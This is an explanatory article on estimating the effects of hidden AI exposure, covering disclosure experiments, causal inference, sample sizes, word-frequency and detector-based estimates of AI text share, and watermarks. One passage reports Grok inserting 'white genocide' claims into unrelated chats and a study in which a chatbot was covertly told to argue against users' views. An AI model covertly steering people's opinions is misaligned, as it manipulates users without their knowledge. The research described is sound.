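# Measuring population-level effects of AI systems when people cannot know they were exposed

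## What hidden exposure to AI is and which effects can be estimated

A person has hidden exposure to AI when they encounter the output of an AI system, or a decision shaped by that output, without recognising it. For example, one person may read a news article drafted by a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and another may take advice from an accountant who consulted a chatbot about it. Neither would say afterwards that they had used AI. Researchers in epidemiology, economics and political science want to know how this exposure, added up over millions of people, affects health, opinions, work and trust.

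Researchers studying an exposure often start by asking people whether they had it, then compare those who did with those who did not. This doesn't work for hidden exposure to AI, because people cannot report what they did not notice. Researchers need another source to identify who encountered AI output. They also need a comparison group that did not encounter it, and such groups become scarcer as the output spreads. How well researchers can meet these needs depends on the kind of exposure and the effect they want to estimate.

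### Four kinds of hidden exposure

The most familiar kind of hidden exposure is unlabeled AI text. For example, someone may read an article about a new health clinic on a small-town newspaper's website and assume that a reporter wrote it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, to analyze about 186,000 articles published online by some 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found a disclosure of AI use in seven.

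AI answers also appear inside services that people have used for decades. A parent who types a child's symptoms into Google may read the AI Overview, the AI-written summary shown with the search results, where they would once have read the top link. Google labels the summary, so the exposure is hidden only if the parent does not notice the label or has forgotten it when surveyed a week later.

Labels cannot help when AI reaches people only through another person. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a patient who reads a newspaper and never uses AI, but encounters it through the judgement of a doctor who uses algorithmic diagnostic tools. Customers of the Chinese retail company Alibaba were in a similar position during the field experiment in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). They chatted with a human service agent who might or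 might not have had an AI assistant.

The remaining kind of hidden exposure, an unannounced change in a model's behaviour, can affect people who know they are talking to a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) give an example in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users could hardly miss such a clumsy change. The researchers made a subtler one for their experiment, instructing a chatbot to argue against each user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

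### What people assume when nobody tells them

Hidden exposure may not shrink as people learn what AI can do, because they may still not suspect its use. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, looked for such suspicion and did not find it. They asked 647 American adults to imagine an email from someone named Alex: a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a job as a nanny, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all of these emails, with light editing to even out their length. Some participants were told that Alex had written the text word by word, some that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about authorship, which was the condition closest to ordinary life. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

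On the combined scale, where zero is the average rating, participants gave Alex 0.39 when told that Alex had written the text and −0.94 when told that Alex had used a chatbot. Those told nothing about authorship gave 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from 0.39. Those told that either was possible gave 0.13.

These scores allow a rough estimate of how much AI use people suspected. If an uncertain reader averages the two possible impressions, weighting each by how likely it seems, the suspected probability of AI is (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39), which Zhu and Molnar put at 19.4%. The same calculation for the participants who heard nothing gives a value slightly below zero. Yet 46% of the sample had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Zhu and Molnar point out that the averaging assumption may be wrong, because falsely accusing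 a sincere friend may seem worse than being fooled. In that case, people suspect more than their ratings suggest. But that would not explain why merely mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the ratings, which suggests that the thought had not occurred to most people.

Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants and different material, including a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that it replicated the first. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that, when nobody mentioned authorship, people who used generative AI at least every other day were no more sceptical than people who never did. When they knew that AI had written the message, the frequent users judged the sender slightly less harshly. The scenarios were hypothetical,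 the participants all lived in the United States, and the messages were wholly AI-generated, whereas real ones often mix human and AI writing. Suspicion may also have grown since 2025.

The experiment measured the effect of knowing about AI use, not the effect of hidden AI, because the text was the same for everyone and only their knowledge varied. A study of hidden exposure needs to vary the text while nobody knows whether AI was used. Disclosed AI use carried a large penalty, but hidden use could have no effect or could favour the sender. If an experiment gives people AI output labelled as such, the effect of the text cannot be separated from the effect of the label.

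### Ambient and personal exposure

Parikh and colleagues borrow the distinction between ambient and personal exposure from research on air pollution. Ambient pollution is the concentration of a pollutant in the air that everyone shares, while personal exposure is what one person breathes in, which depends on where they live and how they spend the day. Ambient AI exposure reaches people through their surroundings whatever they choose, through systems such as search rankings, emergency department triage and insurers' software. Personal AI exposure is a person's deliberate use of an AI tool. People who do not use AI may still be exposed to it, so a study that compares chatbot users with non-users estimates the effect of more exposure relative to less.

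Hidden exposure is mostly ambient, but personal exposure can also be hidden. When a company changes its chatbot without telling users, the exposure is hidden but still personal, because they chose to use the tool.

Pollution research also shows that ambient levels can be a poor stand-in for what individuals receive. Kioumourtzoglou, Spiegelman and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure measurement error in PM2.5 health effects studies*, pooled studies that measured individual people's exposure to fine particles in American cities. Where the nearest official monitor read one microgram per cubic metre higher, people's exposure to particles from outdoors was only 0.31 micrograms higher on average. Predictions from a model of the concentration outside each home tracked exposure more closely, with a corresponding figure of 0.54. Part of the gap arises because people spend time indoors and not all outdoor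 particles get inside.

*Impact of exposure measurement error in air pollution epidemiology* (2011) divides the gap between a monitor's reading and a person's exposure into three parts: the difference between the individual's exposure and the average person's, between the average person's exposure and the true ambient level, and between the true ambient level and the measured one. Each has a counterpart with AI. A detector may misjudge the share of AI text on the web. AI text may make up a much smaller share of what the average reader sees, because hardly anyone visits the sites where most of it appears. An individual reader may also see more or less of it than the average reader.

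The analogy with pollution is imperfect in several ways, some of which Parikh and colleagues name themselves. AI can help people as well as harm them, and moderate use might do good where heavy use does damage, so there is no reason to expect effects to rise steadily with dose. Researchers can compare a polluted city with a clean one, but a single update to a popular model can change what millions of people receive on the same day, wherever they live. Unlike soot, a chatbot also adjusts its output to who is asking and how. The distinction between ambient and personal exposure is unclear too when someone chooses to scroll through health videos that an algorithm has picked. The framework sorts exposures, suggests study designs and includes survey figures on who uses AI, but it does not estimate any effect on health.

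### Counterfactuals, confounding and randomisation

The effect of an exposure is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the exposure. If a woman read an AI Overview before deciding about a vaccination, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it. In *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020) draw the usual conclusion that researchers should estimate average effects in a stated population instead of individual effects, and that they need another group to estimate the outcomes they cannot observe.

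Unexposed people are often a bad stand-in for what exposed people would have done without AI. People who see many AI summaries about vaccines search for vaccines a lot, perhaps because they are ill or already worried. Their vaccination rates would have differed from everyone else's even without AI. Confounding is a difference like this between exposed and unexposed people that would have changed the outcome anyway. Researchers can adjust directly only for the differences they have measured, such as age or previous illness.

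Randomisation balances both recorded and unrecorded traits across groups, on average. If a search company switches on AI summaries for a random half of its users, the two halves will be alike on average in age, illness, worry and everything else. Any later difference between them is due either to the summaries or to chance.

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty due to chance by giving a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. In the basic-income experiment, Velez and colleagues estimated that eight weeks with the covertly persuasive chatbot moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The experiment therefore cannot rule out either no effect on this question or a shift of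 3 points, which would decide many referendums. A report of "no significant effect" is of little use without the upper end of the interval, which shows how large an effect is still compatible with the data.

There are two effects that people regularly confuse, and they can differ several times over. The effect of availability, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average effect of switching a feature on for a group, whether or not each member meets it. The effect on the exposed is the average effect on those who actually met the AI output. In the same experiment the effect of availability, on a three-question scale of attitudes, was 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers typically spread around the average). But many participants never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Assignment to the persuasive chatbot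 raised the share who heard its argument by 51 percentage points, so Velez and colleagues divided:

effect on the exposed = effect of availability / increase in exposure = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Their own unrounded figure is 0.068, and it applies to the people who heard the argument because of their assignment. The division is valid only if the assignment affected people solely through those conversations and did not steer anyone away from them. *Generative AI in Action* shows one way to test the first condition. Some Alibaba agents received access to the AI assistant but never used it. If access alone changed how agents worked, for example by making them feel watched, these non-users should have shown an effect. The analysis found no significant effect on their main outcomes. This is reassuring, although a small effect is easy to miss in a small group.

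Which of the two effects matters depends on who is deciding. Goetghebeur and colleagues use the example of a programme that encourages mothers to breastfeed. A health authority can only decide whether to offer the programme, so it needs the effect of offering it. A mother wants to know what attending the programme, starting to breastfeed or continuing for three months would do for her baby. AI exposure also happens in steps: a company switches a feature on, the feature produces an answer, the user reads it, and the user acts on it. A regulator deciding whether the feature should exist needs the effect of switching it on. This effect is easier to estimate when exposure is hidden, because researchers need to know only who had the feature, not who saw its output.

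One person's exposure to AI often affects other people. This is called spillover, and the discussion so far has assumed that it does not happen. If a user with AI summaries passes on what they read to a friend without them, the friend's views shift too, and a comparison between the two understates the effect of the summaries. Parikh and colleagues observe that one person's use of AI can become another person's ambient exposure, for instance when an algorithm uses the first person's behaviour to choose what their friends see. Some designs can measure spillover, for example by randomising whole towns or networks, but an ordinary comparison of individuals will miss it.

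### Why "the effect of AI" has no single value

*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) uses weight loss to explain why a study must begin by stating its treatment precisely. People lose weight through exercise, dieting, depression, cancer or amputation, and the consequences differ. "Exposure to AI" is at least as vague. It could mean reading an AI-generated weather report in a local paper, a wrong answer about drug doses or a tactful apology from a colleague.

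Studying a single product does not fully solve the problem. Generative AI's output is partly random and also depends on the user's query and context, which *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes as "effectively unique" for each user. Companies also replace their models, sometimes during a study. Two people who both "used the chatbot daily" may therefore have received quite different treatments, and one person's treatment may have changed between March and June.

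Researchers can still estimate an effect under these conditions. As Goetghebeur and colleagues explain, the estimate averages over whatever mix of versions occurred in the data. An effect estimated from the models, users and topics of 2025 therefore applies to 2026 only if the mix stayed much the same, or if the differences between versions do not affect the outcome.

A question about AI's effect has a definite answer only if it specifies the exposure, the outcome, the population and the period. "Does AI search misinform people?" is too vague on all four. Data could answer a question such as how switching on AI Overviews for health searches changed, between March and August 2026, the share of American adults over 50 who know the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

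Defining the exposure includes specifying what would have taken its place. The alternative to an AI-written article in a small newspaper might be an article by a reporter, or no article if the newspaper could not afford the reporter. The same AI-written articles could show a loss of accuracy when compared with a reporter's articles and a gain in local knowledge when compared with no articles. People who disagree about whether AI is good for local news may have different alternatives in mind.

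Some well-formed questions still cannot be answered. Estimating an effect requires that members of the population could have been either exposed or unexposed, a condition statisticians call positivity. If a company updates a chatbot for every user within an hour and holds none back, no users remain on the old version for comparison. Researchers then have to use a substitute, such as the same users a week earlier or the users of a rival product, and each substitute introduces its own confounding.

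### How dilution drives up the sample size

Suppose that reading AI summaries raises the chance of holding some opinion by 1 percentage point, and that 20% of the population reads them. Ignoring spillover, the average effect across the population is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 percentage points. An effect this small is very hard to detect, even though it means 200,000 people with a changed opinion in a country with 100 million adults.

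For a comparison of two equally large groups on a yes-or-no question, the standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the share of people who would say yes, and δ is the difference the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of studies in which there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. With p = 0.5, everything except δ comes to 2 × 2.8² × 0.25 = 3.92. Detecting a difference of 1 point (δ = 0.01) takes 3.92 / 0.0001, or about 39,200 people per group. Detecting 0.2 points (δ = 0.002) takes about 980,000.

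Because δ enters as a square, cutting the exposed share to a fifth multiplies the sample by 25. The same calculation for other shares, always with an effect of 1 point on the exposed, gives:

| Share of the group exposed | Average effect on the group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 point | 39,200 |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 156,800 |
| 20% | 0.2 points | 980,000 |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 3,920,000 |

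Few academic studies reach even the first row. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 2,566 people completed the final survey, and the estimate on the yes-or-no question had a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1.36 points. A study with this precision can reliably detect effects of about 3.8 points or more (2.8 times the standard error). To detect a 1-point effect as reliably, the same design would have needed about fourteen times as many people.

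Knowing who was exposed would cut the required sample to a fifth. Suppose the researchers could identify the people in one group who encountered the AI output and the people in the other group who would have encountered it had the feature been on. They could then compare only those people, among whom the effect is the full 1 point. They would need 39,200 of them on each side, which at 20% exposure means recruiting 196,000 per group instead of 980,000. However, only the company that runs the service is likely to be able to identify the people who would have encountered the output, and only if its systems record when the feature would have appeared.

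A finer outcome measure also helps. In the basic-income experiment, the three-question attitude scale showed a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval that just touched zero, while the result for a yes-or-no version of one of those questions was inconclusive.

### Few measurements and missing baselines

People have worried about these effects much more than they have tried to measure them. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, brought together sixteen investigators and researchers to discuss how to measure such changes. It also reports on a review of 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 about generative AI's harms to the information environment, roughly the whole system through which people produce, find and share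 information. More than a third of these works expressed the fear that AI would undermine democratic decision-making, while nine claimed to measure impact.

The nine studies in the Carnegie count that covered "impact" did so only in a loose sense. They used surveys and experiments to ask whether people could tell AI content from human content, whether they trusted themselves to do so, or whether AI content affected their memory. All were one-off laboratory studies on narrow topics. Parikh and colleagues criticize research on AI and health on similar grounds, comparing it to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. The Carnegie count ends in 2024, and field experiments have appeared since. The basic-income study is one of them, but it was also narrow, covering one chatbot and one policy over eight weeks.

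Lai and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from not having a baseline, a record of how things stood before the technology arrived. Online fraud has a comparatively good baseline because authorities were counting reported losses long before anyone could clone a voice with AI. For covert influence campaigns, the earlier record is mostly separate case studies, so nobody can say with much confidence how many campaigns there were or how large they were, and there is no basis for claiming that AI has multiplied them.

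Researchers need a baseline to tell whether an outcome changed, but a baseline alone does not show what would have happened without AI. Fraud losses might have kept rising anyway, for instance because more people began to use instant payments, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to AI. Researchers therefore also need a comparison group, or at least a record long enough to show the existing trend.

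The workshop advised asking narrow questions in settings where records are kept. A hospital can log when its doctors use AI and link those logs to patient outcomes, and courts could require the parties to state whether they used it. There is no such log for a subject as broad as democracy, but false information about where to vote is specific enough to trace. Researchers can ask people who meant to vote what they had read and whether it sent them to the right place.

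Even a narrow question may need more than one baseline. Lai and colleagues conclude that a study of whether fabricated papers will erode trust in science would need earlier measurements of both the rate of unreliable papers and people's trust in scientific articles. Part of that rate is available from retraction databases, and part is known only to journal editors, because only they saw the papers they rejected. Researchers can still count papers published before ChatGPT, but they can't go back and survey readers from that time.

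## Estimating how much of what people read is written by AI

Software that detects AI text makes mistakes on individual documents, and the mistakes can hurt people. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a short story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing in 2026. Days later, the prize put the story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The story's author denies using AI, and there was no verdict when the paper was written.

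A study of exposure needs to know the share of AI text in a large body of writing, not whether each text is AI-written. Researchers can estimate that share even with a detector that is often wrong, as long as they know how often. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of AI text, gives the example of a web where 5% of sites are AI-written and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 sites, it would flag 500 AI sites and 95 human ones. About one flag in six would be wrong, and the flags alone wouldn't show which. But anyone who knows the 1% error rate could still calculate from the 595 flags that about 500 sites are AI-written.

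### Inferring the share from word frequencies

Many studies of scientific writing skip the detector and use word frequencies. The method comes from Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, who applied it to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge each other's papers. It treats a body of text as a mixture of human and AI sentences in unknown proportions, and it works like this:

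1. Collect reference texts. Researchers take documents that people certainly wrote, usually because they predate ChatGPT, and have a language model produce counterparts. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, for instance, had ChatGPT-4o-mini rephrase the abstracts of journal papers from 2020.

2. Measure word probabilities. For each word on a chosen list, count the share of sentences that contain it, once in the human texts and once in the AI texts.

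3. Work out how probable each new sentence is. If a person wrote sentence i, its probability L_H(i) is a product with one factor for every word on the list: the word's human rate if the sentence contains it, and one minus that rate if it does not. L_A(i) is the same product with the AI rates. If a share α of all sentences comes from AI, the probability of the sentence is

L(i) = (1 − α) × L_H(i) + α × L_A(i)

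4. Find the α that makes the whole collection most probable. This means multiplying L(i) over all sentences (in practice, adding up the logarithms) and searching for the value between 0 and 1 that gives the highest result.

A list with a single word shows what happens. Suppose the word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences, and the new texts have it in 1.8% of sentences. Then

0.01 × (1 − α) + 0.05 × α = 0.018, so α = 0.008 / 0.04 = 0.2

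and AI wrote 20% of the sentences. Maximising the likelihood gives the same answer. If 18 sentences in 1,000 contain the word, the log-likelihood is 18 log(0.01 + 0.04α) + 982 log(0.99 − 0.04α), which peaks where 0.01 + 0.04α equals 18/1,000.

This word is nearly useless for judging any one sentence. A sentence that contains it has a 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.018 = 56% chance of being AI-written, and a sentence without it still has a 19% chance. The estimate of the AI-written share, α, becomes more precise with more sentences. Its 95% interval runs from about zero to 41% with 1,000 sentences, from 13% to 27% with 10,000, and from 19.3% to 20.7% with a million. A longer word list narrows the interval further.

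Step 3 treats words as independent of one another, which isn't true of real prose, so the method needs testing on mixtures of known composition. For the doctoral dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) mixed peer reviews from before ChatGPT with AI-written ones. The method estimated the AI share with an error below 2.4%. Three detectors that classify texts one by one did far worse, and their estimates hardly changed as the true share changed. Adjectives worked better than adverbs, verbs or nouns. In reviews for one 2024 conference, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before.

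The method estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The estimated share did not increase significantly in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals over the same period.

### A placebo test on papers from 2021

The mixture method assumes that human writers today use words the same way the human writers of the reference texts did. Wu and Yao checked this with a placebo test, an analysis run where no effect can exist to see whether it wrongly finds one. They applied the method to journal papers from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, divided into 234 groups by country and field. A correct estimate of the share of AI-written text would be roughly zero in every group.

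With a single set of word probabilities for all papers, the estimated AI share averaged 4.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points across groups. It was about 9% for the United States and at most 1% for Russia, and it reached 17% in economics and management but stayed below 1% in mathematics. The uneven pattern disappeared when Wu and Yao randomly shuffled the country and field labels, so chance does not explain it. Some groups of scholars already favoured the words that ChatGPT overuses before it existed.

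Wu and Yao then estimated word probabilities separately for each group, for example by comparing American economists' writing with AI rewrites of it. The standard deviation fell to 1.6 points. Compared with these group benchmarks, the single benchmark overstated AI use in 2025 for the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-dominant countries, and understated it for Russia, Brazil and Japan. Wu and Yao do not claim that their benchmarks are free of bias, and they used only one language model to make the AI texts.

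The average estimate for 2021 stayed at 4 to 5% even with the separate benchmarks, so text that this method estimates to be 5% AI may contain none. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, report an average AI share of 19% for biomedical papers from 2025. Their figures for 2021 and 2022 were 4.6% and 5.0%, so about a quarter of the 19% could be ordinary human style counted as AI.

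Estimates of change over time are safer than estimates of levels, because a constant bias cancels out of the change. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, estimated that between 2021 and 2024 the AI share in biomedical papers rose from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking countries and from 3.8% to 19.3% elsewhere. The two groups were 2.2 points apart in 2024, but their growth differed by 4.1 points because the estimate for non-English-speaking countries started 1.9 points lower.

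### Excess words and watermarks

A simpler method measures how much more often certain words appear in what people read than expected from their use before ChatGPT. It needs no AI reference texts, but it gives only a minimum for α, the share of sentences written by AI. In the one-word example, the excess is 1.8% − 1% = 0.8% of sentences. This excess equals α times the difference between the AI rate and the human rate. That difference cannot exceed 1, so α must be at least 0.8%, but its true value was 20%. The same excess could come from a few AI sentences that all contain the word or from many that rarely do.

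Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted AI-typical words for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, using English-language web pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, use of a list of these words, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words. Em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2.

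The timing of these increases shows why the counts are a poor gauge of how much AI text there is. AI vocabulary rose mostly within 2023, then grew by only about a fifth from late 2023 to early 2026. Em dash use stayed flat until 2025 and then doubled. Meanwhile, the share of .com pages (of any date) that a detector flagged more than tripled between late 2023 and early 2026. One explanation is that newer models use different words and punctuation from older ones. People may also have learned to delete "delve", or started using it themselves after reading so much AI text. A count of excess words cannot separate these possibilities from a change in the amount of AI writing.

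Watermarks would be less ambiguous. An AI company can watermark its model's text by using a secret key to steer the choice of words, which leaves a pattern that readers cannot see but anyone with the key can test for. Estimating the watermarked share of a text is again a mixture problem, and *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that it has no solution for one popular type of watermark. This type splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, differently for each word, and makes the model pick green words more often. Suppose half of all words are green by chance and a document has 60% green words. A model that always picks green could have written 20% of it, or a model that picks green 70% of the time could have written half. The person testing the document cannot tell which, because how often the model picks green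 depends on which words were plausible at each point, and the tester does not know that.

Other watermarks give every word a score between 0 and 1 instead of a colour. Li and colleagues prove that the share of watermarked text can be recovered for these watermarks too, under mild conditions. In one such scheme, human words get evenly spread scores, while watermarked words tend to score near 1 and rarely near 0, so we can roughly estimate how much of the text is human by counting the scores near 0.

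Even a perfect watermark test detects only text from models that carry the watermark. Editing also erases the watermark faster than one would expect, because each word's score depends on several neighbouring words, so changing one word spoils the scores of the words after it. To run the test, outside researchers would need the company's key or a checking service, either of which the company could share.

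### Correcting an imperfect detector

Most estimates for news and the web come from detectors that classify whole documents. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The flags are a mix of correct ones and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

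true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen adjustment. If a detector flags 12% of articles with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the true share is 0.09 / 0.87 = 10.3%. With a specificity of 0.90 it is 0.02 / 0.80 = 2.5%. The same 12% of flags can mean very different things:

| Specificity | True share if sensitivity is 0.90 | True share if sensitivity is 0.70 |
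|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| 0.97 | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| 0.95 | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| 0.90 | 2.5% | 3.3% |

As long as humans write most text, a detector's specificity matters more than its sensitivity, because any of that human text can be falsely flagged. A detector with a specificity of 0.88 would flag 12% of texts even if AI had written none of them.

Developers usually quote a specificity measured on a benchmark, a standard collection of texts with known authors. This figure can be misleading, as Visokay and colleagues found when they analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the public web. They set the threshold of their main detector, the open version of Pangram, so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On pages archived before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages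 that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, apparently because the detector reacted to page templates. To check that they were false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

Testing on old text also shows whether errors differ between the groups being compared. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) compared AI use in review papers, which summarise other research, with AI use in other computer-science papers. For papers from 2020 to 2022, the mixture method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of the others to AI. They therefore adjusted each group separately, because a single adjustment for both would have left part of this false gap in the results.

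Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody has a representative sample of web pages known to be AI-written. The sensitivity of Pangram's open version for English text ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 on benchmarks it had not trained on. Including texts that resembled its training data would have raised its average for fully AI-generated English from 0.725 to 0.899. Visokay and colleagues calculate that using the higher figure would have understated the amount of AI text by roughly 20%. For other languages, sensitivity was only 0.363, measured on texts written by 2023 models.

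We can't tell from old pages whether a detector's error rates have changed since. If it flags more pages each month, there may be more AI text, or human pages may have changed in ways that cause more false alarms. Visokay and colleagues allowed the error rates to shift once, after 2021, and estimated an AI share of 23.6% for August 2026. Keeping the old error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let specificity drift from month to month, and the estimate for the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Their published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% assumes a single shift, so it is much narrower than the real uncertainty.

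### Light editing and full generation

All these estimates depend on what counts as AI text. A scientist who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar of an abstract and a website owner who generates 500 articles overnight have both used AI to write, but detectors treat their texts differently.

Visokay and colleagues compared two detectors: Pangram's open version, which was trained on labelled examples including AI-edited text, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. On one benchmark of fully AI-generated English, Pangram's open version detected 72.0% of the texts and Binoculars 72.7%. On 258 texts that people had written together with a language model, Pangram's open version flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. In half of these texts, the model had produced at least 77% of the content. Two research teams could therefore study the same newspaper with these detectors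 and report very different shares of AI-written text, even if neither made a mistake.

Researchers sometimes want a detector that rarely flags AI-edited text. He, Ardi and colleagues were looking for websites with little human input, so they tested their system on 328 human-written sites that they had language models polish. The system, which uses Binoculars on 15 pages per site, wrongly classed between one and three of these polished sites as AI-written. It missed only about 2% of fully AI-generated sites.

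The mixture method is also more sensitive to heavy use of AI than to proofreading. Liang used ChatGPT to proofread human-written reviews and found that proofreading alone could not explain the increase after ChatGPT's release, so much of the increase must have come from more substantial rewriting or generation.

*MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates how many words AI changed from how much it changed each one. A single percentage for "AI-edited" does not show this difference, and a text with many small corrections can get the same overall score as a text with one rewritten paragraph. On human texts polished by a model, the detector's overall score rose from 0.085 for the lightest requested editing to 0.317 for the heaviest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of this increase came from the model changing more words, while the average size of each change stayed fairly stable.

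What should count as AI-written depends on which effect on readers is being studied. If the concern is that AI might introduce factual errors, a detector that ignores grammar fixes is preferable, because those fixes hardly matter. If the concern is that everyone's prose is becoming the same, light editing should count too.

### Current estimates for news, science and the web

Recent estimates range from about a tenth to more than two fifths, depending on the kind of text and the method:

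| Text | Period | What the figure measures | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on American newspaper websites | Summer 2025 | Partly or fully AI-generated, by detector | 9% | Russell and colleagues |
| Computer-science papers other than reviews | 2025 | AI share of titles and abstracts, by mixture method (corrected) and by detector | 18.9% and 23.3% | Elazar and Antoniak |
| Computer-science review papers | 2025 | The same | 28.2% and 43.3% | Elazar and Antoniak |
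| Biomedical papers | 2025 | AI share by mixture method, including a baseline of about 5% | 19% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for detector errors | 23.6% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-language web pages | July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing, uncorrected | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Websites with enough English prose | January to July 2026 | Mostly AI-written | 20.9% | He, Ardi and colleagues |

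Visokay and colleagues put the AI-written share of English-only web pages at 32.8%, more than three times Pew Research Center's 10%, although both teams used the same open Pangram model on the same archive. Much of the gap comes from how they prepared the pages. Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other clutter and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They estimate that without this step the detector would flag 13 to 19% of English pages. The teams also used different thresholds. Pew's setup was more cautious, flagging about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' setup flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from that period.

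Many web pages are too old to have been written by a language model, so a reader who mostly follows new material will meet more AI text than the average for all pages suggests. Among pages in Pew's July 2026 sample dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, however, and these may not be typical.

He, Ardi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models. The newspaper estimate is more than a year old. The AI share on the web grew by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, and the share in newspapers may have grown too.

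### From supply to exposure

All of these figures describe what exists, but people read only a tiny part of it, and the AI share of that part could be very different. In music, for example, the streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. Part of this gap arises because streams include decades of older songs, while uploads are all new. But even the 1–3% figure overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, which usually means that software played them to collect royalties.

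To estimate exposure, researchers weight each item by how often people viewed it:

AI share of views = views of AI items / views of all items

A newspaper group might publish 1,000 articles, 90 of them AI-generated. If the AI articles average 200 views and the human ones average 2,000, AI accounts for 9% of the articles but about 1% of the views (18,000 of 1,838,000). The real numbers for American newspapers are unknown, and Russell and colleagues found patterns that could lower or raise AI's share of reading. AI articles were more common at small local outlets, which have fewer readers. But opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles in the same papers, and many of the flagged pieces were by prominent public figures.

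Websites and platforms own most view counts, so researchers often use substitutes. One is PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to a website. It corresponds to how much time a person who clicked links at random would spend on that website. Visokay and colleagues divided the web into six tiers by PageRank. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes sites such as Yahoo and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom tier, which includes small-business and personal sites.

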